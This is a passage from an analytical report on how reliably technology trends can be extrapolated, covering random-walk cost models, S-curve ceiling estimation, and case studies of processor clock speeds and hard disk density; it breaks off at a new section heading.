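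Random steps of size $J$, arriving at an average rate $\lambda$, have a drift of $J\lambda$ and a volatility of $J\sqrt{\lambda}$. Using that volatility as $K$ in $K/\sqrt{T}$ gives the spread in the step model, so the earlier rule still applies. Over long periods, it therefore matters little which model is right. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Price cuts of 20%, arriving at random about every two and a quarter years on average, would produce the same two figures.

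The price of a solar module fails to fall over $T$ years if the shocks cancel out the drift. The chance of that depends only on $|\mu|\sqrt{T}/K$, the number of standard deviations between the drift and zero. Over five years this is 0.10 × 2.24 / 0.15, or 1.49, and a normal variable falls that far below its average 7% of the time. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for other technologies give very different chances:

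| Technology | Drift | Volatility | No improvement in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 12% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 16% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Primary magnesium | −0.04 | 0.09 | 33% | 16% | 8% |
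| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% | 29% | 21% |

Fifty years contain ten separate five-year windows. If each has a 7% chance of showing no improvement, the chance that at least one shows none is about 50%. The chance is higher if the windows can start in any year. A critic who searches the history of a technology like solar power for five bad years will probably find them, even if the drift has never changed.

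Fast-improving technologies seldom stop improving for five years, but their measured rate of improvement still varies a great deal. For DRAM, the standard deviation of the average annual growth rate over five years is 0.38/√5, or 0.17. Within one standard deviation, the measured drift runs from −0.28 to −0.62. At the slow end, the cost halves every 2.5 years and falls fourfold in five years; at the fast end, it halves every 1.1 years and falls 22-fold. About a third of five-year windows lie outside this range. Ten years of data narrow the halving time to between 1.2 and 2.1 years. Trends in AI capability have the same problem, since they often rest on only a few years of data.

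### Bad years that come together

These figures assume that a bad year says nothing about the next one. In the data, bad years tend to follow bad years and good years tend to follow good ones, a pattern that statisticians call positive autocorrelation. To allow for it, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock $v_t$ carry over into the following year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

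If $\theta$ is 0.63, then 63% of each year's shock arrives again a year later. The correlation between the changes in neighbouring years is $\theta/(1+\theta^2)$, or 0.45, and the standard deviation of growth over $T$ years becomes

$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+\frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)}.$$

The second square root widens the spread by 31% for five-year windows and 35% for ten-year windows. The chance that solar modules fail to improve over a five-year window rises from 7% to 13%, and the chance over a ten-year window rises from 2% to 6%. DRAM's halving times, measured over five-year windows, now range from about 1.0 to 3.1 years.

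The value of $\theta$ is much less certain than the drift. Farmer and Lafond could not estimate it separately for each technology because most of their series are too short, so they looked for a single value for all of them. A weighted average of the individual estimates gave 0.25. They also simulated forecasts with many values of $\theta$ and picked the one whose errors best matched the real errors, which gave 0.63. They preferred 0.63 because 0.25 produced errors that were too small.

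Part of the autocorrelation may come from how people record costs. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, so a price cut in November mainly affects the next year's figure. For a random walk that moves continuously, averaging alone creates a correlation of 1/4 between neighbouring changes, which corresponds to a $\theta$ of 0.27. That could account for the lower estimate but not for the higher one, 0.63. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the forecast errors, so it also reflects anything else that makes forecasts miss, including real changes in drift, and is best treated as a cautious allowance.

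*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) uses a later and much lower estimate, 0.19, to forecast the cost of solar modules, although it applies this value to shocks around Wright's law. With 0.19, the chance of no improvement would be about 9% over five years and 3% over ten.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

In a random walk nothing ever undoes a shock. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules by 15%, the forecast for every later year rises by 15% as well. A regression line through the logarithms treats shocks as temporary:

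$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the deviation from a fixed line, and it is independent from year to year. After a bad year, a forecaster using this model should expect unusually fast progress as the cost returns to the line, whereas one using the random walk should expect only the usual drift from a worse starting point.

How erratic a trend should look depends heavily on the choice of model. With fading shocks, average annual growth over $T$ years depends only on the deviations in the first and last years, so its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. If yearly changes in the price of solar modules still had a standard deviation of 0.15, average annual growth over five years would have a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.067, and about one five-year window in 2,300 would show no improvement, instead of one in 15. Someone who wrongly believes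 that shocks fade will mistake ordinary slow periods for proof that the trend has broken.

The evidence favours shocks that last. If they faded completely, a cost that jumped one year would drop back the next, and the changes in neighbouring years would have a correlation of −0.5. Farmer and Lafond mostly found positive correlations instead. After they set aside eight unreliable estimates, $\theta$ was positive for 35 of the remaining 45 technologies. The random walk's more accurate forecasts also support lasting shocks. But few of the series are long enough to test formally on their own, so the conclusion depends on many technologies taken together.

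Some shocks do fade. Baumgärtner and Farmer studied the "balance of system" costs of solar power, which cover everything except the module, such as wiring, labour and permits. The gap between a country's costs and the world average tends to close. On the logarithmic scale, about 85% of the gap remains after one year, 44% after five and 20% after ten. A country that is 20% more expensive than average should therefore be only about 8% more expensive five years later. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this happens because countries learn from one another. For modules, which manufacturers sell worldwide, they use a random walk, in which shocks don't fade. The difference makes sense, because a country can learn from the rest of the world but the world as a whole has no one else to learn from. A bad year in one country is therefore weaker evidence of lasting trouble than an equally bad year for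 the global average.

### How far a forecast can miss

A forecaster who extends a random walk faces two sources of error. The true drift $\mu$ is unknown, and the estimate $\hat\mu$ comes from a limited number of past years. New shocks will also arrive after the forecast. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

If the forecaster averages $m$ past yearly changes, the estimated drift has a variance of $K^2/m$. Over a horizon of $\tau$ years, the error in the drift contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$ to the expected squared error and the new shocks contribute $\tau K^2$, for a total of $K^2(\tau+\tau^2/m)$. The two contributions are equal when $\tau=m$, and at longer horizons the error in the drift contributes more.

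The forecaster doesn't know $K$ either and has to estimate it from the same $m$ changes. Measured in units of the estimated volatility $\hat K$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\times\Big(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\Big).$$

For a ten-year forecast, a base of five yearly changes gives an error of 2 × (10 + 20), or 60. A base of twenty gives 1.12 × (10 + 5), or about 17. Even an infinitely long base would leave an error of 10, because nobody can foresee future shocks.

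The drop from 60 to 17 overstates how much the forecast itself improves. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost only halves, from $30K^2$ to $15K^2$. The rest of the drop comes from a better estimate of the volatility. With only five changes to go on, a forecaster can easily underestimate the volatility and draw error bars that are far too narrow. To correct for this, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which has a longer tail than the normal distribution when $m$ is small.

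At a drift of −0.10, for example, the cost of solar modules should fall 2.7-fold in ten years. If the estimated volatility is 0.15, the 95% range around that forecast extends by a factor of about 10 in each direction with a five-year base, and by a factor of 3.4 with a twenty-year base. With the five-year base, the range therefore runs from a 27-fold fall in cost to an almost fourfold rise. With autocorrelation at 0.63, the figures of 60 and 17 become roughly 100 and 30, although the formula is only approximate for such a short base.

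Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, using 33 yearly changes and a $\theta$ of 0.63. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast has held up well so far. They started from $0.82 per watt, and Baumgärtner and Farmer put the module cost in 2023 at about $0.26. The two figures use dollars of different years and may be defined differently, but they imply that the cost fell a little more than threefold in ten years, compared with the 2.7-fold fall in the forecast. The difference is well within one standard deviation. One success proves little when the interval is this wide, and testing the method on many technologies gives stronger evidence.

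### Six thousand forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals. The data for many of those 39 stop in about 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book the data came from. The other technologies include hard disks and Japanese beer.

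To test the method, they made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date that use only the data available then. At each date they estimated the drift and volatility from the five latest yearly changes, forecast every later year in the series and recorded the errors. They used only five changes so that they could make more forecasts. They made 8,212, of which 6,391 looked no more than twenty years ahead.

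These 8,212 forecasts are far from independent because their windows overlap. A series of $N$ years yields $(N-6)(N-5)/2$ forecasts, so long series dominate. The price of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 forecasts, about a third of the total, and for a fifth of the forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting all technologies equally did not change the overall picture. They also judged their results against simulated data with the same lengths and overlaps.

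The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to $\tau+\tau^2/m$, as the formula predicts. But with independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With $\theta$ at 0.63, the match was good at almost every horizon from one to twenty years. This is partly because $\theta$ was chosen to fit, but a single number could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons at once. At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though up to eleven years ahead this bias could not be distinguished from chance.

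Farmer and Lafond also varied the base period from four to sixteen yearly changes. The errors shrank as the base grew, about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. If drifts had changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. The shrinking errors are probably the study's best evidence that most slow spells are noise. Fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data for a base longer than sixteen years. Extending the base to 35 years left only five technologies, but the results were similar.

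Replacing time with cumulative production doesn't remove the noise. Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. When forecasts based on Moore's law were far off, those based on Wright's law were usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

A technology that improves quickly might be expected to improve smoothly as well. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement:

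$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76\,|\mu|$$

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility among the 53 technologies. It predicts a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology with a drift of −0.10, and 0.40 for one with a drift of −0.50. Solar modules have a volatility of 0.15, which is higher than the line predicts for their drift.

Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. The step model offers another explanation. If technologies differ much more in the size of their steps than in how often the steps come, drift and volatility both rise in proportion to step size.

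The relation means that rapid growth protects a forecast against noise less than one might expect. A fast-improving technology is less likely to make no progress for five years, but an error in its estimated drift is larger in absolute terms and compounds over the whole forecast. A change of one standard deviation in five-year growth multiplies or divides the result by 1.4 for solar modules and by 2.3 for DRAM.

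### How long a real slowdown takes to show

Suppose that the drift really does halve one day and stays there. Growth measured over the next $T$ years will differ from the old drift by $|\mu|/2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $K/\sqrt{T}$. For the difference to reach two standard deviations, which is a common threshold for taking a result seriously,

$$\frac{|\mu|}{2} = \frac{2K}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = 16\left(\frac{K}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

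This gives 36 years for solar modules and 11 years for DRAM. A complete stop would show up four times sooner, and a loss of only a quarter of the drift would take four times as long:

| Lasting change in the drift | Solar, independent shocks | Solar, $\theta$ = 0.63 | DRAM, independent shocks | DRAM, $\theta$ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 9 years | 17 years | 3 years | 5 years |
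| Halves | 36 years | 68 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| Falls by a quarter | 144 years | 273 years | 46 years | 86 years |

Even these times are optimistic. After 36 years the average result reaches the threshold, so there is still an even chance that the actual result falls short of it. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knew the old drift exactly. For solar modules, an estimate from 33 yearly price changes has a standard deviation of 0.026. Two standard deviations are 0.052, more than the 0.05 by which the drift would fall, so no amount of later data could make the halving stand out by two standard deviations. For DRAM, with 36 yearly changes on record, allowing for uncertainty in the old drift lengthens the wait from 11 to about 17 years.

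A slowdown of less than two standard deviations can still be evidence that the trend has changed. Suppose the price of solar modules is the same after five years as it was at the start. With independent shocks, this is 2.3 times as likely when the drift has halved as when it hasn't changed. Someone who had put the chance of a halving at 10% should raise it to about 20%. Five years of flat DRAM prices would be 14 times as likely after a halving, which should raise the same 10% to about 60%. The same slow spell is weaker evidence for a technology whose price is more volatile relative to its drift.

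Price data alone will therefore rarely reveal a moderate slowdown in time to be useful. Evidence about its causes, such as a manufacturer cancelling its next factory or engineers reaching a known physical limit, can provide good reason to expect a slower underlying trend much sooner.

### What the random walk leaves out

The largest omission from Farmer and Lafond's model is any change in the drift itself. They acknowledge that some of their technologies had clear breaks in trend, but they did not model them. Those breaks contributed to the errors they measured, so their error bars allow for breaks as frequent and as large as those in their sample. A forecaster with particular reasons to expect a break should use wider error bars.

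The sample may make progress look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using each complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They removed 13 technologies on this basis, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and ethanol from Brazil. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse would probably have been removed, even though extrapolating its early trend would have produced a wrong forecast.

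Normally distributed shocks also fail to capture very large jumps, because such shocks are symmetrical and seldom extreme, whereas a jump can be enormous and always goes in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their forecast errors, but their 53 series add up to only about 1,000 years of data. At Grace's rate of roughly one large discontinuity per thousand years, we would expect only one in the whole collection.

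Finally, breaking a total cost into its parts can show why its decline slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no lasting decline. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more and more slowly. They expect the cost of wind power to reach about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. A random walk fitted to the total would extend the past rate of decline, eventually projecting costs below $35.

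## How a technical limit bends a trend, and what follows

A technology that nears a technical limit slows down, and unlike a run of bad luck, the slowing lasts until somebody finds a way round the limit. The usual model is the S-curve, and the simplest S-curve is the logistic. A quantity $x$ starts out growing at a rate $k$, and its growth rate falls as it approaches a ceiling $L$:

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{x}{L}\right), \qquad x(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

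Here $t_0$ is the year in which $x$ reaches half the ceiling. On an ordinary graph this is the steepest point of the S. On a logarithmic scale no S appears at all. The curve is a straight line that bends over and goes flat, and the bend comes late:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99$k$ | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.90$k$ | 3.3 |
| 25% | 0.75$k$ | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.50$k$ | 1.0 |
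| 90% | 0.10$k$ | 0.15 |

On a logistic curve, a technology at 10% of its ceiling has 3.3 doublings left and still grows at 90% of its original rate. Climbing from there to 90% of the ceiling takes $(\ln 81)/k$ years, where $k$ is the original continuous growth rate per year. That is about 13 years for a technology that starts out doubling every two years.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

If two technologies have the same $k$ and have both reached a performance of 10, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000, the first grows at 0.99$k$ and the second at 0.999$k$. If both started out doubling every two years, $k$ is 0.347 and their growth rates differ by 0.003 a year. Farmer and Lafond's relation between drift and volatility implies yearly shocks of about 0.28 for a technology improving that fast, about 90 times the difference between the two growth rates.

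Even after 13 years, the two technologies are hard to tell apart by their levels. The first has reached 500, half its ceiling, and its growth rate has halved. The second is at about 900. The gap between them is 0.59 on the logarithmic scale, but the random shocks accumulated over 13 years have a standard deviation of about 1.0. Someone who expected the higher ceiling would therefore see nothing unusual in the first technology's level, even though it has only one doubling left.

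Forecasters who fit an S-curve early get an uncertain estimate of its ceiling, usually one that is too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated thousands of series of 50 yearly observations from a logistic curve with a known ceiling, added small random deviations, and fitted a curve to each series without using that ceiling. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the true value, and half of all estimates fell between 20% and 55% of it. A common alternative fitting method, nonlinear least squares, had a median of 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

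The estimates of $k$ were about right at every stage, because the early slope is enough to determine it. Many pairs of ceiling and midpoint fit that slope almost equally well, so the data don't show which pair is right. In the 5% case, the true midpoint was ten years away, but the typical fit put it at seven. Forecasts from such fits followed the real curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below it.

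Wagenvoort also proposes a correction. He simulates new series with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall below the one used to generate the series, and scales up the original estimate to compensate. In his simulations this removed the bias from the median estimate, though the middle half of the estimates still ran from 60% to 125% of the true ceiling. The correction requires the right model of the noise, and it worked less well when the noise was large. For solar capacity, he estimates noise about five times as large as in his main simulations. His simulations also assume that shocks fade, and the ceiling should be even harder to estimate where shocks accumulate, as they seem to in most cost data.

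### Adoption is easier to forecast than performance

A second result seems to contradict all this. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected the growth curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested their method with hindcasts. Their point forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and from a starting point at 5% of the eventual level. They used a more flexible curve,

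$$\frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} = k\left[1-\left(\frac{Q}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right],$$

where $Q$ is the amount of adoption. With $\beta$ at 1 it is the logistic. Wagenvoort's thesis puts the best value across the technologies at about 2/3, which makes growth slow down sooner. At 10% of the ceiling it has already dropped to 78% of $k$, compared with 90% for the logistic.

The Bayesian method forecasts better because it starts from what other technologies did, so the forecaster does not have to find the ceiling in one short series. That only works because the 120 curves have similar shapes. The sample is also favourable, since it contains only technologies that had finished growing. A forecaster at the time can't tell whether a product is at 5% of its eventual level or at 50%, which researchers know only afterwards.

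These curves describe diffusion, or how many people use a technology, while most of the trends in this report describe performance or cost. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) treats the two as separate curves and attributes the slowing of diffusion to a saturated market. Phones, for example, can keep improving long after nearly everyone owns one. A market often has a ceiling that anyone can estimate beforehand, such as the number of households, but nobody can count up the possible performance of a battery or a computer program in this way. A forecaster of performance therefore has only the curve to go on. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by the time the fit is certain, most of the development has already happened, so the curve has little use as a forecast. S-curves fitted to AI scores have the same problem.

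### One curve after another

A long exponential trend can consist of technologies that each hit a ceiling, provided that new ones keep arriving. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted a sum of $n$ logistic curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013:

$$T(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{K_i}{1+e^{-r_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

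Each wave $i$ has its own ceiling $K_i$, growth rate $r_i$ and midpoint $\tau_i$. "Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density" identifies six waves. In each, transistor density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly grew for three years or more. The paper links the waves to inventions such as the silicon gate around 1971 and lithography with deep-ultraviolet lasers in the 1990s.

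As in the Step And Wait model, the long-run drift is the average step divided by the average wait. If each ceiling is $R$ times the one before and the waves come $\Delta$ years apart, the drift is $\mu = \ln R/\Delta$. Faster growth within each wave makes the rises steeper and the pauses longer but doesn't change the drift. In Burg and Ausubel's results, the midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average and each ceiling is about 14 times the last, which gives a drift of 0.31 per year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

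The number of waves is uncertain. Two waves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, fit the same data, though six did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Fitting six waves means estimating eighteen parameters from at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel also set their starting values with an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it was likely to find that pattern. A flat stretch in the data for one company's best chip may reflect the company's release schedule rather than a technical limit.

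The formula also shows the effect of a late successor. Suppose ceilings rise tenfold every nine years, a drift of 0.256, and the next technology arrives five years late. Performance stays at the old ceiling until then, and when growth resumes it is a factor of 3.6 below the old trend. What happens next depends on later technologies.

### What can follow a limit

If later technologies arrive at the old intervals, growth resumes at the old rate, but the delay is never made up. On a logarithmic graph, the new line runs parallel to the old one and below it. If every later technology also takes fourteen years instead of nine, or brings a smaller gain, growth continues at a lower rate. In the example, the longer interval lowers the drift to 0.164, a doubling every 4.2 years. The old measure may also stop improving, and the trend may continue in a different measure that engineers work on instead.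 A reset is a lasting change in the slope or in the measure, so a delay followed by a full return to the old rate does not count as one.

A delay and a lower rate are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a trend doubled every two years until it hit a limit. If it stalls for four years and then resumes its old rate, it will have grown 8-fold ten years after hitting the limit. If its drift immediately halves instead, to one doubling every four years, it will have grown 5.7-fold. Ordinary volatility can easily hide that difference. But after twenty years the figures are 256-fold and 32-fold, so a forecaster who picks the wrong one will be off by a factor of eight.

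### Processor clock speed

A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades faster clocks were the simplest reason why each new computer ran old programs faster. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published the rule behind this, now known as Dennard scaling. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame list its parts. If a new generation of chips shrinks every length by a factor of 1.4 and lowers every voltage by the same factor, then:

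1. Each transistor takes half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. A transistor switches when charge builds up on its gate, which acts as a small capacitor. The gate has half the area, but the insulator beneath it is 1.4 times thinner, so the capacitance $C$ falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. The energy of each switch is proportional to $CV^2$. Since $V^2$ halves, the energy falls by a factor of 2.8.
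4. The gate charges in 1/1.4 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses half as much power.
6. Twice as many transistors at half the power produce the same heat per unit of area.

Under the rule, each generation would therefore bring more and faster transistors with no extra heat to remove. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how the industry departed from it. Chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s. They also doubled clock speed every generation. Smaller transistors accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and design changes, such as splitting the work into shorter steps, accounted for another factor of about 1.4. These choices helped raise the power per unit of area thirtyfold.

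The rule ended because a transistor never switches off completely. Some current leaks through even below the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures from Horowitz and colleagues imply a tenfold increase for every 80 millivolts the threshold drops. That rate depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it. Lowering a 300-millivolt threshold by a factor of 1.4 reduces it by 86 millivolts and makes the leakage about twelve times larger.

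While leakage was tiny, a twelvefold increase did little harm. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, report that it became a significant part of total power in the 90-nanometre generation, when supplies had come down to between 1 and 1.2 volts. At that point a lower threshold would have raised the total power for the same performance. The supply voltage had to stay up as well, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and the threshold. With a fixed voltage the sums come out very differently:

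| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

Heat that doubles every generation soon exceeds what any affordable cooling can remove. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that a second limit appeared at about the same time, when the insulator under the gate became less than seven atoms thick and leaked badly. In 2007 manufacturers got around this second limit by switching to a hafnium oxide insulator, but the thermal leakage remained.

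About eight chip generations separate the 2-micrometre chips of the early 1980s from the 130-nanometre chips of the early 2000s. At a doubling per generation, clock speed rose roughly 250-fold in twenty years. The growth then stopped, and a Wikipedia passage quoted in *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025) puts clock speeds at about 4 gigahertz, and power at about 100 watts per processor, since 2005. Twenty more years of the old trend would have brought clock speeds to about 1,000 gigahertz. An essay in the magazine Asterisk dates the break to 2004 and The Shape of Code dates it to 2007, which illustrates that even a very hard limit bends a trend over several years.

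According to Horowitz and colleagues, Dennard pointed out in 1974 that a transistor's threshold voltage could not shrink for ever. The nature of the limit was therefore public thirty years before it took effect, but a line fitted to clock speeds in 2000 would not have shown the limit.

Transistors kept shrinking while clock speeds stood still. In Burg and Ausubel's data, density rose more than tenfold in the wave centred on 2008, although they also see miniaturisation slowing after 2000. Designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed and use less power, because a slower circuit needs less energy per operation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that two further generations could put four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32% faster. The chip would do 5.3 times the total work,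 compared with 8 times under the old rule, which is four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Progress on the new measure helped some users less. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program run more than ten times as fast. Graphics chips gained much more because their work divides easily, and according to the *Asterisk* essay, their operations per second have doubled about every two years. By the same account, the cost per transistor, which Moore had put at the centre of his law, stopped falling in 2011 as each generation became more expensive to make. After 2011, a forecaster could therefore have had good evidence that Moore's law was over or that it still held, depending on the measure.

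### Hard disk density

The long-run doubling time of hard disk density, about two years, conceals very different periods. A chart by Grochowski and Halem (2003) shows growth of 25% a year, then 60% once drives had magnetoresistive heads, which read weaker magnetic signals, and then 100% after an improved version of those heads arrived:

| Period | Growth in density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
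| Up to about 1990 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Most of the 1990s | 60% | 1.5 years |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | 100% | 1 year |
| Early 2010s | under 15% | 5 years or more |

The trend is called Kryder's Law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. The name comes from the title of a 2005 *Scientific American* article. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* gives the rate as a thousandfold increase in density every 10.5 years, or 93% a year. That rate reflects the trend's fastest period, which lasted only a few years, so anyone who extrapolated from it was assuming that exceptional growth would continue.

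The limit comes from the magnetic grains that store the data. Each bit covers a patch of grains magnetised in the same direction. Heat can flip a grain at random, and the average time before that happens is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{f_0}\,e^{K_uV/k_BT}.$$

In this formula $V$ is the volume of the grain, $K_u$ measures how strongly the material holds its direction, $k_BT$ is the thermal energy and $f_0$ is at least a billion per second. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) puts the safe value of the exponent at about 60. With $f_0$ at a billion per second this gives an average of 3.6 billion years. A grain only 13% smaller in each direction has a third less volume, so its exponent is 40 and its average time is seven and a half years. (The margin has to be generous, because a disk has an enormous number of grains and the smallest ones flip first.)

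Engineers can't simply use fewer grains for each bit, because that makes the signal noisier. They also can't switch to a material with a larger $K_u$, because the write head is too weak to magnetise it. Researchers call this the trilemma of magnetic recording.

A technology can keep improving well after it meets an apparent limit. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) recounts that thermal flipping first became noticeable at 35 billion bits per square inch, when grains were just under 10 nanometres wide. Better heads and more uniform grains then raised density another twentyfold without shrinking the grains. In *Hard Drive Directions*, a Seagate presentation, Anderson (2009) marks one earlier theoretical limit as broken and expects perpendicular recording, the method then in use, to reach between 500 billion and 1 trillion bits per square inch before needing a successor. That estimate of the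 ceiling turned out to be good, as density was about 700 billion in 2014.

The estimates of when a successor would arrive were bad. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year, so that a small two-disk drive in 2020 would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40. Drives in 2009 had about 400 billion bits per square inch (The Register, 2009). At 40% a year they would pass 1 trillion within three years, so the forecast depended on a new recording method arriving by about 2012.

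The leading candidate was heat-assisted recording. A laser briefly heats the spot to be written, which makes its magnetic direction easier to change, and the bit becomes stable again as it cools. The technology arrived many years late. By 2014 small drives held about 500 gigabytes per disk, and The Register (2014) judged that the growth still required was not going to happen. Reaching 20 terabytes per disk in six years would have required growth of 85% a year. In the early 2020s even full-size drives with assisted recording, which have more and larger disks, held no more than 20 terabytes in total, as Tom's Hardware's *As HDDs gain capacity their areal density barely growth* reports. Kryder and Kim's rate implies a density of 16 trillion bits per square inch by 2020. Growth of 15% a year from 1 trillion in 2015 would have produced only 2 trillion, so the forecast was probably too high by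 a factor of eight or more.

Others made the same mistake. In 2009, a Hitachi executive predicted that density would reach 2.4 trillion by 2013 or 2014, more than three times what drives achieved. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes an industry roadmap from that year that still projected growth of 30% a year, to 10 trillion by 2025, despite several slow years. All three forecasts relied on new recording methods arriving on time. Heat-assisted recording is now widely adopted, according to *Electrically controlled Heat Assisted Magnetic Recording in Intercalated 2D Magnets* (2026). It may yet restore the old growth rate from a much lower level, but density grew more slowly up to the early 2020s.

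The growth figures alone would not normally have proved to a forecaster in 2014 that this was more than a slow spell. Density grew by about 12% a year from 2009 to 2014. If it was as volatile as the costs of other technologies that improve by 40% a year, that result was 1.8 standard deviations below the 40% trend, or 1.4 if bad years tend to cluster. Moreover, *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), on DSHR's Blog, points out that magnetic disks had been among the smoothest trends in Sood and colleagues' study of steps and waits, whose data ended in 2009. The better evidence was that drives were approaching the density at which engineers had said the method would reach its limit, and the replacement was not ready.

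### Technical and commercial causes

Physical limits caused the heat per unit of a processor's area to climb, but economics determined where designers stopped raising clock speeds. Dennard, Cai and Kumar mention liquid cooling through tiny grooves in the back of the chip, which would have allowed hotter and faster processors. Power levelled off at about 100 watts because more cooling wasn't worth the cost in an ordinary computer when extra cores offered another way to use the transistors.

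DSHR's Blog's *The medium term prospects for long term* (2016) dates the slower fall in hard disk cost per byte to 2010, the year before floods in Thailand stopped much of the world's disk production and drove up prices. The floods therefore cannot explain the start of the slowdown. By 2014, the post finds, a byte cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The blog estimated in 2013 that about three quarters of the earlier fall in cost had come from rising density, so slower density growth alone would have slowed the fall in prices a great deal.

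Commercial decline then made things worse. Flash memory took over phones and cameras, and the market for disks in personal computers shrank. StorageNewsletter's *Moore's Law Turns 50* describes disk makers cutting development budgets and staff and moving what was left to fewer, safer projects. The technical trouble caused part of this decline, because disks that improve slowly lose buyers to flash sooner. The timing suggests that the physical limit came first and that lack of money prolonged the wait for a successor, but no one can say how soon heat-assisted recording would have arrived with full budgets.

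According to the same article, chip makers had an advantage over disk-drive makers because many markets helped to pay for their advances. An advance in making transistors can be used in processors, memory, communications and storage, while a better recording head is useful only in a disk drive.

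## How growth comes to depend on rising investment

Each advance in chips cost more than the last, so chip makers needed many markets to pay for them. Growth in many other fast-improving technologies also comes partly from better methods and partly from spending more every year. A forecaster who extends such a trend also assumes, often without noticing, that the spending will keep rising.

### What remains when spending goes flat

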